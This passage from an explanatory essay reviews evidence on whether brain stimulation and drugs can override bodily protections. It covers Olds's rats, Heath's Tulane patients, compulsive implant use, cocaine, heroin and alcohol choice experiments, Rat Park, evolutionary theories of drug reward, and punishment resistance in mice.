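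These results suggest that the state of the body adjusts the value of food before the brain compares it with other rewards, and that the signal from the current enters after this adjustment. Suppose the taste of a food produces a signal *f*, and the body multiplies it by a weight *w* that is high when the animal is hungry and falls as it fills up. The food is worth *w* × *f*, while the current is worth a fixed amount, *c*. If *c* lies between the value of food to a hungry rat and its value to a full one, the rat will eat first and go to the lever once food is worth less than the current. A rat will starve only if *c* exceeds *w* × *f* even when *w* is at its highest.

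This is a simplification, because at some sites hunger also raises *c*. But it helps to explain why rats with weaker stimulation could look after themselves while others in the same experiment could not. It also explains why a rat doesn't tire of the current as it tires of food, since pressing the lever puts nothing in its stomach and so produces no signal of fullness to stop it.

The current also has the advantage of reaching the brain as soon as the lever moves, while a rat has to pick up, chew and swallow a food pellet. Shizgal notes that rewards, including stimulation, lose value roughly hyperbolically with delay. A reward worth *A* now is worth about *A* / (1 + *kD*) after a delay *D*, where *k* measures how impatient the animal is. If *k* were 0.5 per second, for example, a two-second delay would halve the reward's value.

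Animals will also choose a weaker reward over a stronger one if the weaker one comes often enough, and a rat can stimulate itself thousands of times an hour, a much higher rate than any meal provides. The harm from missing meals builds up over days, and when the rat chooses, hunger is its only sign of that harm.

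## What did patients do when they controlled their own stimulation?

Unlike rats, patients who control their own brain stimulation can describe how it feels and why they continue. Some of the first to control it were patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans. His group began implanting electrodes in people's brains in 1950, at first to treat schizophrenia. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, puts the total at about 100 patients over three decades. Heath gave only a handful of them buttons to stimulate themselves, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*.

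### Heath's patients at Tulane

One of these patients, B-7, had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. A small stimulator let him choose which of several points in his brain to stimulate, and a counter recorded his choices for 17 weeks. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, taken from a book by the brain-stimulation researcher José Delgado, reports that he most often chose a point in the septal region, where some of Olds's rats also had electrodes. He said that pressing this button felt "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. Pressing the button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

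B-7 therefore had reasons to press besides enjoying the current. Pressing helped him stay awake, and he may have kept hoping for the orgasm. Heath described two patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) and concluded that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. So frequent pressing is weak evidence that the current feels good.

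Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy, a history of drug abuse, and depression that had repeatedly put him in hospital. For limited periods, Heath gave him a device with buttons that stimulated different regions of his brain. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's figures for the button for the septal region: 1,200, 1,500 and 900 presses on three occasions. B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and he protested each time Heath's staff took the device away.

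B-19 pressed 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds. Olds's rats with electrodes in the front part of the hypothalamus pressed at roughly the same rate.

Neither man's case shows an override of bodily protection. B-19's sessions were too short for him to starve or become seriously sleep-deprived, and he did not have to endure pain to continue. B-7 had his stimulator for months, but Delgado's account does not describe him neglecting himself, and the current relieved a symptom of his illness. Heath did not give his patients a test comparable to that of Olds's rats, which had to give up food or cross an electrified grid to get stimulation.

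### Could the patients have been pleasing Heath?

B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath then used the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual, when American psychiatrists officially classed homosexuality as a disorder. He showed B-19 a pornographic film and paid a woman to have sex with him while the electrodes were connected. Heath claimed that the treatment had worked. *The man who fried gay people's brains* (Colvile, 2016) reports that John Goethe, a colleague of Heath's who knew B-19, remembered him as "sort of asexual" and unhappy about many other things. Goethe also said that B-19 had asked Heath for help with his sexuality.

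Consent was a problem in other Tulane experiments too. In 1963 Heath's group described a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures, who had a lever and a button that could deliver "rewarding" or "aversive" stimulation. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, note that the published account never mentions his consent or whether he understood the purpose.

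These conditions also weaken the evidence. A patient who depends on a doctor for treatment, or perhaps for lenient handling by the police, has good reason to do what the doctor seems to want. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein criticised Heath's work in a 1973 book. He told Colvile that, according to people he had spoken to, many patients pressed because they thought Heath wanted them to and did not really enjoy it.

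Heath's expectations also seem to have influenced patients in another of his projects. He claimed to have found a substance, taraxein, that produced symptoms of schizophrenia when he injected it. His colleague James Eaton said that patients acted strangely because they realised Heath expected it, and that the injection did not change their behaviour when other doctors gave it.

Heath could have tested this explanation by sometimes disconnecting the button, as Olds and Milner had done with their rats' lever, without telling the patient or the staff watching him. But Valenstein faulted him for working without proper controls.

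Other surgeons later stimulated the septal region to treat severe pain, and their results give some independent evidence that stimulation there can feel pleasant. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes a 1967 study of six patients who felt more comfortable during stimulation, although only one got satisfactory pain relief. In another group, 12 of 19 patients got partial relief, and stronger currents produced well-being and relaxation. But another surgeon noted flushing and nausea. The pleasant effects in these patients were much milder than those reported for B-19.

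### The woman who could not leave the dial alone

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a much clearer case of harm. To relieve a 48-year-old woman's chronic pain, surgeons had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, in an area that relays sensation from the left side of the body. According to Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button*, she had already tried drugs, acupuncture and spinal surgery, and an earlier electrode had helped for only six months. Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant* adds that she had a history of alcohol abuse and sometimes took more opioid painkillers than her doctors prescribed.

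Soon after the operation, she noticed that the stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. She intensified them by leaving the current on at 75% of its maximum and adding short bursts at full strength. She became strongly aroused but did not reach orgasm.

According to the report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, at her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but she always demanded it back after a short break. Over the last two years covered by the report, she also had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, went through periods of compulsive water drinking, and became almost completely inactive.

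Portenoy et al. examined her with the current on and off. During stimulation, her left side became weak and lost sensation, her verbal abilities got worse, and the stress hormone cortisol rose. She had also had several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Chemical Mind reports that her score on a memory test fell from about 96 to 64 over roughly three years. Inactivity, anxiety and painkillers could all have contributed to that decline, so the current may not have caused all of it.

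The patient's requests for limits on her stimulation are the best evidence that it outweighed her concern for herself. She recognised the harm and wanted protection from it, but after a while without the stimulation she wanted it more than protection. As with Brand's leprosy patients, the safeguard failed because she could undo it, in her case by demanding the stimulator back.

The sore finger is harder to classify. Surgeons had placed the electrode to reduce pain, and stimulation numbed the left side of her body. If she turned the dial with her left hand, she may barely have felt the sore while the current was on. In that case the stimulation reduced the pain that would have warned her to stop, as well as giving her a reason to ignore it. Pricking the finger with the current on and then off would have shown whether stimulation dulled the pain there.

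One well-documented case is enough to show that a person with a stimulator can neglect her body and her family to use it. But it can't show how likely this is, or how much the patient's chronic pain and history of substance abuse contributed. Nobody tested whether she would have gone without food or endured severe pain for the current. She may have started pressing partly for pain relief, although Chemical Mind says she continued after the relief had worn off.

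### How often do people overuse their implants?

Only a few similar cases have appeared since. Mind Hacks describes a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who discovered that switching his stimulator off and on gave him a "morphine like" sensation, which he came to enjoy. According to Gizmodo, a patient with Tourette's syndrome got erections when he stimulated himself with his implant. Neither account describes neglect like that of Portenoy's patient.

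Surgeons have implanted deep brain stimulators in well over 100,000 people, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Even if there were ten published cases of compulsive self-stimulation, the reported rate would be below one in 10,000. This estimate is rough, and the true rate is probably higher because patients may hide the problem and doctors do not publish every case.

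The low rate is also weak evidence about how tempting the current can be, because surgeons usually place these electrodes to control movement and most patients can't turn up the current as they please. The risk could be much higher among people who have an electrode at a rewarding site and free control over the current, but there have been too few of them to calculate a useful rate.

Parkinson's patients with implants can also develop compulsions unrelated to operating the stimulator, such as gambling or binge eating. Stimulation can therefore affect self-control, but this is a different problem because the patient isn't seeking the current. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020) found in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* that these compulsions became less common after surgery in most studies. This may be because dopamine drugs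 for Parkinson's can cause the same compulsions, and patients often need less of these drugs after surgery.

Individual patients differ widely from the average. *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation* followed 55 people for six months and found that these behaviours had worsened in 27.3% and improved in 29.1%. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions*, a 2025 review, describes patients whose gambling stopped after surgery and others whose gambling began or got worse, even though they were taking less medication.

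Stimulating a brain region involved in reward does not necessarily make people more compulsive. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man who received an electrode in the nucleus accumbens, an important part of the reward system, for an anxiety disorder. His anxiety did not improve, but he became less dependent on alcohol. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a man who became hypersexual at 3 volts or more. His doctors controlled the setting, and his libido returned to normal when they reduced it to 1 volt. If he had controlled the voltage himself, he might not have turned it down.

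### Wanting and liking

B-7 kept pressing a button that left him impatient, and Portenoy's patient kept turning a dial that she sometimes begged others to take away. The psychologist Kent Berridge explains this kind of behaviour by distinguishing *wanting* (being driven to get something) from *liking* (enjoying it when you get it). Hungry people usually want food and like it, but Berridge argues that different brain systems produce wanting and liking, and that one can grow without the other.

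Most of the evidence comes from rats. Researchers measure wanting by how hard a rat works for a reward, and liking by its facial reactions to a taste. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* explains that rodents and human infants share many of these reactions to sweet and bitter tastes. According to *On the physiology of jouissance*, drugs that interfere with dopamine do not change rats' reactions to sugar, and raising dopamine is not enough to give people pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes liking to a few small, easily disrupted brain areas, and wanting to a larger, more robust system that uses dopamine. An electrode that excites many fibres at once might therefore strengthen wanting without producing much liking.

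Berridge reread the records on B-19 in 2004 and concluded that B-19 was enjoying himself less than his pressing suggested. Gizmodo's *What's It Really Like To Have Your Pleasure Center Stimulated?* summarises the reasoning that a truly satisfying button should not need another press every few seconds. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) argues more broadly that the classic "pleasure electrodes" may not produce pleasure. Berridge told Chemical Mind that "no one would sign up for such an electrode" based on the description given by Portenoy's patient.

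Frequent pressing is weak evidence that B-19 felt no pleasure. Someone who eats one crisp after another may enjoy every one, and B-19 may have pressed often because each pulse gave him a short burst of pleasure. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, reported that stimulation made him euphoric and relaxed. They described "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation," in a passage quoted in BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath*. According to a HuffPost article, he found the stimulation intensely pleasurable, though it is doubtful that it changed his sexuality. These accounts are largely Heath's descriptions of his own experiment, so they aren't conclusive, but they make it hard to maintain that B-19 felt no pleasure.

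Portenoy's patient also described her erotic sensations as pleasurable. Her requests for limits show that she was conflicted about the stimulation, but she could still have enjoyed it, just as a heavy drinker may enjoy every drink and still ask a relative to hide the bottle. The rat experiments are also limited, because a rat's facial reaction to sugar may not reveal whether an electric current feels good.

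The human cases therefore better support a modest version of Berridge's claim, that people can want stimulation far more than they enjoy it, than the claim that they do not enjoy it at all. Even the modest version makes an override harder to correct, because a patient may keep returning to the dial after it has stopped giving her much pleasure. If wanting depended entirely on liking, she would lose interest as the stimulation became less enjoyable.

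## When do drugs win over food, company and health?

Very few people have had an electrode in a rewarding part of the brain, but hundreds of millions take drugs that act on the same reward system. Johanson and Balster (1978) reviewed experiments in which rats and monkeys worked for injections of drugs into their own veins. The animals in the first experiments were already physically dependent on opiates, so they may have been trying to avoid withdrawal. But in later experiments, animals that were not dependent injected themselves with morphine, stimulants, barbiturates and alcohol, so an animal evidently doesn't have to be in withdrawal to seek a drug. Whether it will give up food, company or its health for the drug depends a great deal on what else is available.

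### How drugs reach the reward system

A sweet taste reaches the reward system in several steps. Sugar activates receptors on the tongue, nerves carry the signal to the brainstem, and cells there pass it on to the midbrain, where other cells release dopamine into the ventral striatum. Drugs skip most of these steps. Cocaine stops cells from taking back the dopamine they have released, so it accumulates. Heroin and morphine quiet the cells that normally restrain the dopamine cells. Nicotine excites the dopamine cells both directly and by stimulating nerve endings that excite them. According to *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008), almost all researchers agree that recreational drugs raise dopamine in the ventral striatum, although they understand the mechanism better for opiates than for other drugs.

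Fullness reduces the value of food, but not of an injected drug or an electric current to the brain. Rats still pause between doses. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) reports that rats with free access to cocaine waited an average of 4.3 minutes after a 0.25 mg dose and 17.4 minutes after a 1.5 mg dose, so a dose six times as large raised their hourly intake by only about half, from 3.5 mg to 5.2 mg.

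The rats seem to have stopped pressing the lever when they had enough cocaine in their blood and started again as it wore off. This was a kind of satiety, but it didn't depend on what the body needed. It passed within minutes, and the rats were then ready for another dose, however thin they had become.

### Cocaine at any hour

In 1976 Johanson, Balster and Bonese gave rhesus monkeys unlimited access to cocaine and similar stimulants, and several died. A large enough dose of cocaine can kill an animal directly through convulsions or heart failure, so the deaths don't show that the monkeys preferred stimulants to food.

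In 1978, Aigner and Balster let monkeys choose between an injection of cocaine and 5 grams of food every 15 minutes, day and night. The monkeys almost always chose cocaine, and they kept choosing it as often even as they became increasingly short of food. The researchers stopped the experiment after eight days because they feared for the monkeys' health.

This result is in one way more striking than that of the rats that starved beside a stimulation lever, because those rats had an hour a day in which to eat, while the monkeys had 96 choices a day between food and cocaine. A monkey could have chosen food one time in four, received 120 grams of it and still had 72 injections of cocaine, but the monkeys chose food less often than that.

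It is less clear that cocaine outweighed the monkeys' hunger. Stimulants suppress appetite, so a monkey with cocaine in its blood all day may have felt much less hungry than an equally underfed monkey without it. In that case, cocaine reduced the monkey's hunger as well as competing with food. Offering the monkeys only food soon after an injection would have shown how much appetite they had left.

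In 1985 Bozarth and Wise compared cocaine with heroin in rats that could inject themselves at any time for 30 days. Ninety percent of the rats on cocaine died, compared with 36% of those on heroin. According to the study's description, quoted in that year's news report *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, the cocaine rats tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight, while the heroin rats kept grooming, maintained their weight and looked healthy.

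More than a third of the heroin rats died, although as a group they had not neglected themselves. The most likely cause is overdose. Opioids slow breathing and also dull the distress of getting too little air, so that distress may fail to rouse an animal that has overdosed. The rats apparently still got hungry, but hunger doesn't protect against overdose.

Such experiments led to the claim that an animal with unlimited cocaine will always take it to the exclusion of everything else, often until it dies. Peele and DeGrandpre reviewed the research on animals and people and rejected this claim. They argue that cocaine is a strong reward but not a unique one, and that animals weigh it against whatever other rewards they can get, which are very few for a rat alone in a bare cage.

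### Rat Park

In the late 1970s the psychologist Bruce Alexander and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada suspected that caging rats caused much of their drug-taking. They built Rat Park, an enclosure with about 200 times the floor area of a standard cage, where male and female rats lived together and had objects to play with. They offered plain water and a sweetened morphine solution to these rats and to others living alone in cages. The caged rats drank much more morphine.

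The famous Rat Park result has not replicated consistently. Bruce Petrie reported a failed replication in a 1996 paper, *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption in Wistar Rats*. He suggested that genetic differences between the rats might explain the original finding. The method also has a weakness. Alexander sweetened the morphine to mask its bitterness, so a rat that drank less of the solution may have disliked the taste more or wanted the sugar less.

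Other evidence supports the general idea better than Rat Park does. According to *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, isolation, defeat by other animals and disrupted parental care generally lead rodents to take more amphetamine, cocaine, alcohol and heroin later. The habits of an animal's companions also seem to affect how much it takes. *Friend of the Devil*, a review of social influences on drug use, reports that rats living in groups took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any.

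But Rat Park changed the rats' space, company, play and chances to mate all at once, so it could not show which of these competed with the drug. Later experiments offered one alternative at a time.

### Sweet water or cocaine

Lenoir and colleagues gave rats two levers. One delivered an injection of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day a rat tried each lever twice and then chose between them eight times, at ten-minute intervals. The rats had unlimited food and water in their home cages.

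Overall, 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water. Among 43 rats that had never had either reward before, only one preferred cocaine. The cocaine was clearly rewarding, because rats chose it over plain water and over a lever that delivered nothing. Lenoir and colleagues then tried to shift the preference, but the rats went on choosing sweet water. The researchers raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, although cocaine took only about six seconds to act, and increased the number of lever presses required for either reward from two to eight.

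Past cocaine use made surprisingly little difference to whether rats preferred cocaine to sweet water. Eleven rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks, and their intake rose from about 7 mg to 26 mg a day. Such a rise is one of the main signs of addiction in rats, but none of these rats preferred cocaine when given the choice. Another 24 rats had learned to prefer the cocaine lever to one that gave nothing, but only two still preferred it once the other lever gave sweet water.

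*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes an experiment that measured how much more rats valued sweet water than cocaine. Cocaine always required two presses, while the number required for sweet water gradually rose to as much as 16 times that, until the rats switched to cocaine. The switch shows that the preference for sweet water has a limit, and the method puts two very different rewards on one scale, as Shizgal did with sugar and electric current.

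These results suggest that animals don't always choose the reward that releases the most dopamine. Lenoir and colleagues pooled earlier measurements and found that cocaine raised dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sugar or saccharin did. They suggest that dopamine receptors may become less responsive when cocaine floods them with dopamine, or that sweet tastes may act more strongly on the brain's own opioids. Cocaine also causes stress, and rats new to it hesitated before pressing its lever. But rats with a long history of cocaine no longer hesitated much, and they preferred sweet water just as strongly, so stress is probably not the main reason.

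Experiments that offer rats only one reward give a different impression. *Sugar addiction*, a review, concludes that animals are less motivated to work for sucrose than for cocaine or heroin, and that researchers often have to deprive them of food before they will seek sugar vigorously. How hard an animal works for a reward when it has no alternative is apparently a poor guide to what it will choose.

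The sweet-water experiments are strong evidence that cocaine is not irresistible, because rats chose saccharin over it. They are weaker evidence about inherited protection, because the rats were well fed and saccharin could not nourish them. Lenoir and colleagues even suggest that very sweet drinks act as exaggerated versions of a natural stimulus and can overcome an animal's normal control of its eating.

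The alternative reward offered may also explain part of the contrast with Aigner and Balster's monkeys. Most of the monkey experiments offered food that was barely sweet, and some made the animal work ten times as hard for food as for cocaine. However, in one experiment under otherwise equal conditions, all the monkeys preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. The pellet may have been too small or too dry to compete. Monkeys may also be more vulnerable to cocaine than rats, in which case the rat results would be less reassuring about humans.

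### Company or a drug

Marco Venniro and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) let rats choose between a lever that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), the rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. The study, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), found the same result in both sexes, with different drugs and doses, and in rats that scored high on a test for signs of addiction. Company protected the rats less if it came after a delay or if they were punished for choosing it.

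Venniro told *Addiction Professional* that his experiment was quite different from Rat Park. His rats chose each time between one dose of a drug and one meeting with another rat, and they didn't have to live in a pleasant place.

Company and drugs seem to compete partly because they act on the same brain region. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that meeting young rats activated certain brain cells in adult rats, and that the adults would then work to have those same cells stimulated.

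Alcohol gave the opposite result. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) let 32 male rats choose between alcohol and a short meeting with a cagemate. Twenty-eight preferred alcohol, two preferred company, and two had no clear preference. In case cagemates were too familiar, the researchers offered another 32 rats a meeting with a stranger, and all 32 preferred alcohol.

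Half of this second group lived alone for at least two weeks beforehand. Isolation made company more attractive, since these rats pressed more than twice as often for it when it was the only reward. But when they could choose between company and alcohol, they still took alcohol about 96% of the time. They chose the two equally often only once alcohol required 28 presses and company required two. The group-housed rats still favoured alcohol at 32 presses, although they completed fewer trials.

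Augier and colleagues had earlier tested more than 600 rats of the same strain with alcohol and saccharin, and only about 15% chose alcohol. Most rats of this strain would give up alcohol for a sweet drink but very few would give it up for company, so no single percentage can describe how often a drug is chosen over other rewards.

The vast majority of rats offered cocaine or saccharin turned away from the drug, as did Venniro's rats. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* states that the vast majority of animals do so when they have broader choices, but this is too general. The alcohol experiments and the monkeys that chose cocaine over food are clear exceptions.

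A drug can displace food or company when the drug is strong and immediate and the alternative is weak, slow to arrive or hard to get. Drugs do not defeat inherited drives in general, since rats taking heroin kept their weight and most rats with access to cocaine soon gave it up for something sweet. In these experiments, an animal that chose the drug lost only another reward, so they do not test the same thing as experiments in which the drug also brings a painful shock.

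Delay may matter more for people than for rats. Venniro's rats could have company within moments of pressing a lever. Someone who gives up heroin may have to wait months to regain a job or a friend's trust, while the drug remains available.

### How many users become dependent?

Most people who try an addictive drug do not become dependent on it, though smokers are probably an exception. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a large American survey from the early 2000s to estimate that about 68% of nicotine users become dependent at some point in their lives, compared with 23% of alcohol users, 21% of cocaine users and 9% of cannabis users. James Anthony and colleagues (1994) used an older survey to estimate a figure of about 23% for heroin.

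The same older survey gave only 32% for tobacco. The difference probably comes from who counted as a smoker and whether the researchers allowed for people who would become dependent later. The heroin figure needs particular caution because it dates from before fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, became common in the American drug supply, and because household surveys miss many users who are homeless, in prison or dead.

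Heroin and cocaine give a much more intense high than tobacco, so the pleasure of a single dose can't explain these rates. A smoker who takes ten puffs from each of 20 cigarettes gets 200 small doses of nicotine a day. Getting them usually doesn't mean giving up meals, work or friends, so nicotine doesn't have to be more rewarding than any of these.

Dependence also differs from overriding a protection. A dependent smoker usually feels hunger and pain normally. The first cigarettes often cause coughing and nausea, but these fade with repeated use, so experience weakens one of the body's warnings. Lung damage then builds up painlessly for decades, so pain offers no protection until very late. A smoker may know about the danger, as Brand's patients knew about theirs, but feels nothing unpleasant when lighting up.

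### Why are animals open to drugs at all?

Biologists think that plants evolved nicotine, morphine and cocaine as poisons to deter plant-eating animals. The evidence is especially good for nicotine. When researchers altered wild tobacco plants to make less of it, the plants lost three times as much leaf to animals. Chemical defence also has a drawback, because tobacco plants that raised their defences when nothing was attacking them produced 26% less seed. Sullivan and colleagues argue that a plant would gain nothing from such a poison if animals enjoyed it, and that animals should have evolved to find it unpleasant. Yet people and animals seek out these poisons, which Sullivan and colleagues call "the paradox of drug reward".

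In an influential 1997 paper, Nesse and Berridge argued that the reward system evolved in a world without pure drugs, where a strong reward signal usually meant that something had improved the animal's chances of surviving or reproducing. A drug produces the signal without the benefit. It can also block unpleasant feelings that would otherwise warn the user. They reasoned that people would probably have evolved some resistance if they had lived with such drugs for hundreds of generations.

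Sullivan and colleagues reply that our ancestors did live with plant toxins, and they point to the liver as evidence. Humans and other mammals have a large family of enzymes, called cytochrome P450, that break down foreign chemicals, including plant toxins. Many of these enzymes took on that job about 400 million years ago, around when plants and animals spread on land. If humans had later stopped meeting plant toxins, mutations in many of these genes would have become harmless, and enough should have built up to disable them. But a study of 11 of the genes in 93 people found that variation that changes the enzyme was only about a quarter as common as variation that doesn't, which suggests that natural selection has been removing the changes.

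Some genetic differences between populations also match the drug plants in their regions. Many people in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey carry extra working copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like substances. The opium poppy is native to the region around Turkey, and people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, a plant with an amphetamine-like effect. Exposure to these drugs may have favored the extra copies, but the enzyme also breaks down many other chemicals, which could instead explain them.

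Enzymes that clear plant toxins are good evidence that human ancestors regularly ate those toxins, but much weaker evidence that the reward system has any defence against drugs. An enzyme that takes several hours to clear a toxin can save an animal from poisoning without preventing the burst of dopamine that teaches it to seek the toxin again.

The speed of modern drugs matters. Swallowed cocaine peaks in the blood after about an hour, while injected cocaine takes effect within 30 seconds. Fischman and Schuster reported in 1982 that a volunteer given four to five times the usual dose over an hour felt no stronger effects than people given the usual dose within a minute, despite having about three times as much cocaine in the blood. Coca leaves deliver cocaine slowly, so they may have done very little to train our ancestors to seek it.

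Sullivan and colleagues answer that people in traditional societies also smoke drugs, or chew them with substances that speed up absorption, and that these methods are simple enough to be more than 100,000 years old. Even if they are that old, they could explain resistance only in humans. Rats do not smoke or inject drugs outside laboratories, so the way pure drugs reach their brains there is certainly new to the species.

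The second part of the reply is harder to dismiss. New users of tobacco typically feel sick, and many other plant drugs cause sweating, trembling or nausea, so the body does recognise these drugs as toxins. In 1976 Wise, Yokel and de Wit found the same contradiction in rats, for which amphetamine was rewarding and aversive at once. The rats worked to obtain injections of the drug, and those same injections made them avoid a new flavour they had tasted beforehand.

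Learned taste aversion may explain how both can be true. It links illness mainly to flavours, and injection appears to bypass this protection, which evolved to work through the mouth. A drug that enters through a vein has no taste, so any aversion attaches to whatever the rat last ate or drank, while the reward attaches to the lever. Lenoir and colleagues offered the cocaine lever before the saccharin lever each day, in case the cocaine made the rats dislike the sweet water.

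That can't be the whole answer for people, who taste tobacco smoke and alcohol and take them again anyway. Hagen, Sullivan and colleagues (2009) focus on this question in *Ecology and neurobiology of toxin avoidance and the paradox of drug reward*, and propose that humans may have evolved to use some plant toxins for their own benefit. The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar, provides a model. Eating nicotine makes healthy hornworms grow less efficiently, but it protects them from a wasp whose young live inside them. Farmers also use tobacco to rid cattle and sheep of worms. If our ancestors carried many parasites, a taste for nicotine might have done them more good than harm.

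This idea suits tobacco and betel nut, which both contain chemicals that kill worms, better than it suits heroin or cocaine. It also allows for a mismatch with modern life. Sullivan and Hagen (2002) accept that seeking drugs may be harmful today even if it once helped, and argue only that drugs were plentiful in the ancestral world. Sullivan and colleagues propose testing the idea directly by infecting animals with worms and seeing whether they eat more of substances that act like nicotine.

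## Why does punishment stop some animals and not others?

An animal that keeps taking a drug when doing so brings pain as well as reward acts directly against an inherited protection, as Olds's rats did on the electrified grid. Some animals give up a drug soon after taking it starts to bring a shock, while others carry on with the same drug, dose and shock. Researchers use the term *punishment resistance* for continuing to seek a reward despite pain or another penalty.

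### How many animals persist

With most drugs, only a minority of animals persist despite punishment. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, cite rat experiments, including one by Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004), in which roughly one in five animals that had learned to take cocaine eventually counted as addicted. In their own test, mice took cocaine for 12 days, then got a shock with every third infusion. Of 22 mice, 5 took nearly as much as before, 16 almost stopped, and 1 fell in between. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, a later experiment with the same shock, 8 mice were resistant to the punishment and 27 were sensitive to it. In *Prelimbic cortex is involved in the regulation of morphine-induced conditioned place preference*, 9 of 37 mice kept returning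 to a chamber they associated with morphine, even though they got a two-second shock whenever they entered it.

These proportions depend partly on where researchers draw the line. *Punishment-Induced Suppression of Methamphetamine Self-Administration* classed seven of 16 rats as resistant and nine as sensitive, based on whether shocks had cut their intake by 60%. A single cut-off like this produces two groups even if the rats' responses vary continuously. Pascoli and colleagues classed mice as resistant if the drop was less than 20% and sensitive if it was more than 80%. Almost every mouse still fit one group or the other, so their division seems to be real.

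Longer drug use appears to make animals more likely to persist despite punishment. Vanderschuren and Everitt reported in 2004 that rats' cocaine seeking became compulsive after prolonged use. Among the methamphetamine rats, those that later kept taking the drug despite shocks and those that cut back had taken similar amounts for the first three weeks. In the fourth week, before any shocks, the rats that later persisted took 15.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the others took 11.2. The higher intake may have made them persist, or the same susceptibility may have caused both.

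### Light instead of a drug

Cocaine affects several chemical signals in the brain, so experiments with it can't show whether dopamine alone is enough to make an animal persist. Pascoli and colleagues therefore used light instead of the drug. They gave dopamine cells in the midbrains of mice a light-sensitive protein and implanted an optical fibre, so that a laser could make the cells fire. Pressing a lever switched on the laser five seconds later. The mice could stimulate themselves up to 80 times a day, and they were soon reaching this limit within an hour.

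After 12 days of this and three shorter sessions for comparison, every third stimulation came with a half-second foot shock, and a new signal warned the mice. The researchers had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice from working for sugar. Of 13 mice that pressed for sugar water, 11 stopped when the shocks began and two cut down. Of 34 mice that pressed for light, ten cut their self-stimulation by more than 80%, 23 kept it within 20% of its earlier level, and one fell in between. Hardly any of the 34 came close to the group's average reduction, which would be roughly a third.

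Activity in dopamine cells is therefore enough to make some mice persist through pain. It is also more effective than cocaine, since 68% of the mice persisted despite the shock for light that activated these cells, compared with 23% for the drug. The comparison with sugar is less informative because those mice had as much ordinary food as they wanted, and hungry mice might have put up with the shock.

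### A connection that switches the behaviour

Pascoli and colleagues compared the two groups by counting recently active cells in 15 brain regions. One region that stood out was the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes and is involved in decisions. It was more active in resistant mice, but not in mice that received the same shocks without controlling them, so the shocks alone did not explain the activity.

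The researchers then used a drug to quiet this region in 16 mice modified to respond to it. Only five of these mice resisted the shocks, whereas 23 of 34 untreated mice had. In a second round without the drug, 14 of the 16 resisted. The drug round always came first, so the mice might have got used to the shocks by the second, but that would not explain why so few resisted in the first.

In 2018 the same group, at the University of Geneva, published a larger experiment. Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) reports that 60% of the mice kept stimulating themselves despite the shock and 40% quickly stopped. These mice differed in the connection from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a deeper region that helps produce voluntary actions. According to Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018), activity in this connection rose before the persisting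 mice pressed the lever. The junctions between its cells were also stronger in the persisting mice than in those that had stopped, untrained mice, or mice that had received shocks but had no lever.

The stronger connection could have been a by-product of persisting, so the researchers changed its strength directly. In mice that had stopped, they strengthened it with light pulses at 20 per second for one minute, and the mice began to stimulate themselves despite the shocks. In persisting mice, they weakened it with one pulse per second for five minutes, together with a drug that blocks a type of dopamine receptor, and the mice stimulated themselves less. Both changes in behaviour lasted six days. Silencing the cells during a session also reduced self-stimulation, but only while the light was on.

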